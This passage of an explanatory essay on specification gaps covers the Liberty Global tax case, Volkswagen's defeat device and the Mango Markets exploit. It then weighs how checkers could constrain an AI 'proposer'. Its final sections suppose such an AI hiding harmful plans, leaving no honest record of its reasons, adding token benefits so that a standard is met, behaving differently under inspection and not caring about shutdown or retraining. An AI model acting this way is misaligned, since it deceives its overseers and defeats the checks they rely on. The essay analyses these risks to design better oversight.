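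The government relied instead on the economic substance doctrine. US courts have disregarded empty transactions for tax purposes since a Supreme Court decision in 1935, and Congress wrote the doctrine into the tax code in 2010. A transaction has economic substance only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, aside from its tax effects, and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose other than saving tax. Liberty Global admitted that its first three steps failed both parts of this test, but argued that the doctrine didn't apply because the company had complied with the code and some of the steps were ordinary business choices.

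The judges rejected this by two votes to one. The majority treated the four steps as a single transaction, partly because the company had carried them out within four days. They warned that advisers could otherwise protect any scheme by including some ordinary steps. The court disregarded the first three steps, which eliminated the paper earnings and made the whole gain taxable.

A court that looks past the words of a rule needs another way to tell what its drafters wanted. Congress sometimes grants tax benefits for transactions that have no economic point, as it did for certain companies set up by US exporters, and then the economic substance doctrine doesn't apply. In the Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global v. United States* (2026), an order of 17 August, three of the twelve judges voted to rehear the case. Judge Allison Eid, who dissented, thought the majority's test gave taxpayers too little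 clarity. Her dissent from the order cites a 2025 decision in which the US Tax Court required a separate finding that the doctrine is relevant before applying its two-part test. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *Tenth Circuit Liberty Global Decision Unfortunately Supports Broad Interpretation* argues that courts should use the doctrine only when it is clearly needed.

Several other countries have a general anti-avoidance rule, legislation that serves the same purpose. Under the UK's Finance Act 2013, the tax authority can cancel the tax advantage from an arrangement if nobody could reasonably regard entering into it as a reasonable course of action. Because someone has to decide what is reasonable, such a rule catches more schemes than a list of prohibited ones but is harder to apply in advance.

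### Volkswagen's test detector

Project Soy used a gap in the specification, but Volkswagen's diesel cars broke a written rule, and the usual check failed to catch the violation. US law bans "defeat devices", which weaken a car's emission controls outside the test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen installed software that detected emissions tests and turned the controls fully on only during them. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, at up to 40 times the permitted level.

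The test was easy to detect because it was predictable. In the laboratory, a car runs on rollers through a published sequence of speeds while its steering wheel stays still, which rarely happens on a road. Every laboratory measurement was accurate, and repeating the test would have given the same result, because each run would have switched the emissions controls on again.

Measuring emissions under different conditions exposed the software. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, measured emissions from cars in use. Their results raised the questions that led regulators to the software, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* lists affected cars from model years 2009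 to 2015, so Volkswagen had been selling them for years by then.

The EPA then made its testing less predictable. Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015) reports that the agency wrote to carmakers that it was adding evaluations designed to look for defeat devices. From September 2017 the European Union also required new car models to pass a test on public roads. A road test is harder for a car's software to recognise, but recognising it is still possible because the EU's test must stay within published limits on temperature, altitude and driving style. A carmaker could design a car that is clean within those limits and dirty outside them.

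### Mango Markets and the word "borrow"

Mango Markets was a cryptocurrency exchange run by a program that automatically lent money to users with enough collateral. The program valued the collateral at current market prices without checking how those prices had come about. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg used the program to withdraw about $110 million.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a trader opens two accounts and has one sell the other a contract that tracks the price of 100 million tokens, each worth 4 cents. The trader then buys tokens on other exchanges until the price reaches 54 cents. One account has gained $50 million on paper and the other has lost the same amount. The program lets the winning account borrow $45 million against its gain. The trader withdraws the loan and abandons both accounts. When the token's price falls back, the collateral is almost worthless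 and the exchange's other users have lost their deposits.

Eisenberg called this a "successful and legal trading strategy", but in 2024 a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, market manipulation and wire fraud. Bloomberg Tax's *Crypto Trader’s Fraud Conviction Undercuts Exchange Code Defense* (2024) quotes a lawyer who doubted that wire fraud law covered the case, because Eisenberg had not deceived any person and "didn't even lie to the machine".

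The trial judge, Arun Subramanian, came to a similar view in May 2025 and acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, the judge found no evidence that users had to promise to repay what they borrowed. Mango Markets had no terms of service, and "borrow" was only a button label. The program had also measured the collateral's actual value at that moment, so Eisenberg hadn't misstated it.

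Subramanian also threw out the two commodities convictions, but he did so because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district. That part of the ruling doesn't make the trades lawful. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the judge did not excuse Eisenberg's trades on other exchanges merely because Mango's program permitted the loan. He assessed them by their effect on the wider market.

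In a brief of 22 December 2025, prosecutors asked an appeals court to overturn the acquittal. They argue that "borrow" ordinarily implies an intention to repay, and that Mango's user guide said borrowers had to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they repaid the loan. They add that banks also approve loans by computer, and that nobody thinks this makes it legal to defraud a bank. The appeal still appeared to be undecided in early December 2026. DL News' *Court dispatch* reports that defendants accused of tricking automated trading programs have cited Eisenberg's acquittal in their own case.

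The two sides disagree about whether the specification was only the program or also included the user guide and the ordinary meaning of "borrow". If it was only the program, Eisenberg can't have violated it, because whatever the program accepts is allowed. On the broader reading, the program accepted a loan that broke the rules. People who deploy an AI behind an automatic checker can at least settle this beforehand by writing down what the checker is for. That would give them grounds to reverse a harmful action the checker had accepted, provided the action is reversible.

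### Using AI to search the law

Liberty Global and its advisers spent June to December 2018 on Project Soy. Software could search for such plans much faster. If tax law offered 50 types of lawful step, there would be 50⁴, or 6.25 million, possible four-step sequences. That is far too many for a team of advisers to examine, but a computer could examine them if someone can write the rules in a form it can process.

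*Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a system that translates legal language into a formal language and passes it to a planning program. Such a planner takes a description of the situation, a list of permitted steps with their effects, and a goal, then searches for a sequence of steps that reaches the goal. If the goal is a tax bill that the legislature would consider too low, any sequence it finds is a candidate loophole. The result depends on the translation, as it does when people translate mathematics into Lean. An error can produce a loophole that doesn't exist in the law or hide one that does. The paper also mentions 2024 work that treats tax law as software and uses a language model to look for inconsistencies.

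Language models can also work from the law's ordinary text. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested the leading models of the time on US tax-reduction strategies. The models had to interpret and verify known strategies, fill in missing parts of others, and devise complete strategies from scratch. One model found a strategy that appeared to be new. The researchers want tax agencies to use such models to find abuses first, but advisers can use them too. The result is evidence that models can find gaps in the rules, but it doesn't show that the strategies they find would hold up in court. A new strategy can still fail there, as Project Soy did.

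In 2016 Erik Hemberg and colleagues at MIT simulated the contest between tax schemes and auditors, using a known abuse of US partnership law. They let a population of schemes and a population of audit policies evolve together. Schemes that saved more tax without attracting an audit survived and produced variants, as did audit policies that caught more of the schemes. When the audit policies adapted to one type of scheme, other types spread, and this cycle repeated without either side winning permanently. The simulation covered one small area of law, but it shows how a checker that learns only from the schemes it has caught can keep falling behind.

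### How the three cases came to light

All three cases became public in unusual ways. Liberty Global paid the tax, then filed an amended return and sued the government for a refund of almost $110 million, which put its plan before a court. Outside researchers happened to measure Volkswagen's emissions on the road. Eisenberg defended his trades in public. More careful companies might have escaped notice by using a smaller tax scheme or reducing emissions controls only slightly.

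Known cases therefore overrepresent schemes that were large, conspicuous or badly hidden, and they can't show how many others succeeded. They also make the remedies look more effective than they are, because courts can only rule against schemes that somebody brings to them. A proposer that wants its harm to stay hidden would produce schemes more like the undetected ones than the famous ones.

### Four remedies and an AI proposer

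Broad standards, such as good faith and economic substance, address specification gaps because they apply even to schemes nobody has thought of. In 2010 a committee of the US House of Representatives justified such standards by arguing that no set of rules could prescribe the right outcome for every conceivable transaction. A company could similarly tell its checker to reject any purchase that no reasonable buyer would make, which would stop the $95 pen.

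But a broad standard, unlike a fixed rule, needs a person or a trained model to judge what is reasonable, which brings back all the ways of fooling them. The Tenth Circuit had the company's internal documents, its admissions and more than seven years of hindsight, which a checker may lack. An AI proposer may leave no honest record of its reasons. Project Soy was also an easy case under the two-part test because its first three steps had no business purpose. An AI that knew the standard could include a real benefit in each harmful plan.

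Later penalties work by changing what a scheme is worth. Suppose a scheme saves $100 million in tax and has a 20% chance of discovery, after which the company must pay the tax plus a penalty of 40%. On average the company still gains

0.8 × $100 million − 0.2 × $40 million = $72 million.

The penalty would have to be $400 million, or 400% of the tax, to bring the average gain to zero. Even that deters only someone who minds losing money, and an AI proposer owns nothing that a court could take. Its developers could threaten to shut it down or retrain it, but the threat wouldn't work if the AI doesn't care about its future, or if a single accepted proposal would achieve its goal. Penalties can still give the companies that deploy AI a reason to pay for better checking.

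Random inspection is more promising because it works even if the proposer doesn't fear being caught. If an inspector thoroughly examines a random 5% of proposals before they take effect, and always recognises the harmful ones, it will stop about 5% of the harmful proposals that the ordinary checker misses. The chance of catching at least one of 100 such proposals is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, after which people could stop using the proposer. This suits harms like Volkswagen's, which recur in every car. It does little against a proposer that needs to succeed only once, since a single harmful proposal escapes inspection 95% of the time. The inspector would have to examine every proposal for an irreversible action.

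Inspections also work only if the proposer can't tell which proposals the inspector will choose and the proposals don't behave differently under inspection. Some of the benefit of inspecting people would be lost with an AI. A study summarised in *LLMs4All* (2025) found that tax audits significantly reduce avoidance and that the effect lasts after the audit. Companies presumably behave better because they expect consequences, which an AI may not mind.

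Revising a rule closes a gap once somebody has found it. Liberty Global's executives knew that the US Treasury planned to close the gap they were using and that the new regulation could apply retroactively to their sale, but they went ahead. The Treasury issued the regulation in 2019, and a district court then struck it down because the Treasury hadn't first given the public notice and a chance to comment. Developers can change an AI's checker much faster, and Lean's kernel can be changed in an hour. But even a fast revision comes too late to stop the first harmful proposal, and while a revised rule can recover unpaid tax, it can't restore a destroyed backup or recall a released virus. Developers also have to close gaps as quickly as the AI finds them, and in Zeng and colleagues' experiments repeated repairs did not keep out stronger models that could read the checkers' code.

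Revising the rules before anyone relies on them avoids some of this delay. A company could have AI models search a new specification for gaps, as Blair-Stanek and colleagues recommend for tax agencies, and fix any they find before the proposer sees the specification. The company would need to use models it has reason to trust, or several that can't coordinate.
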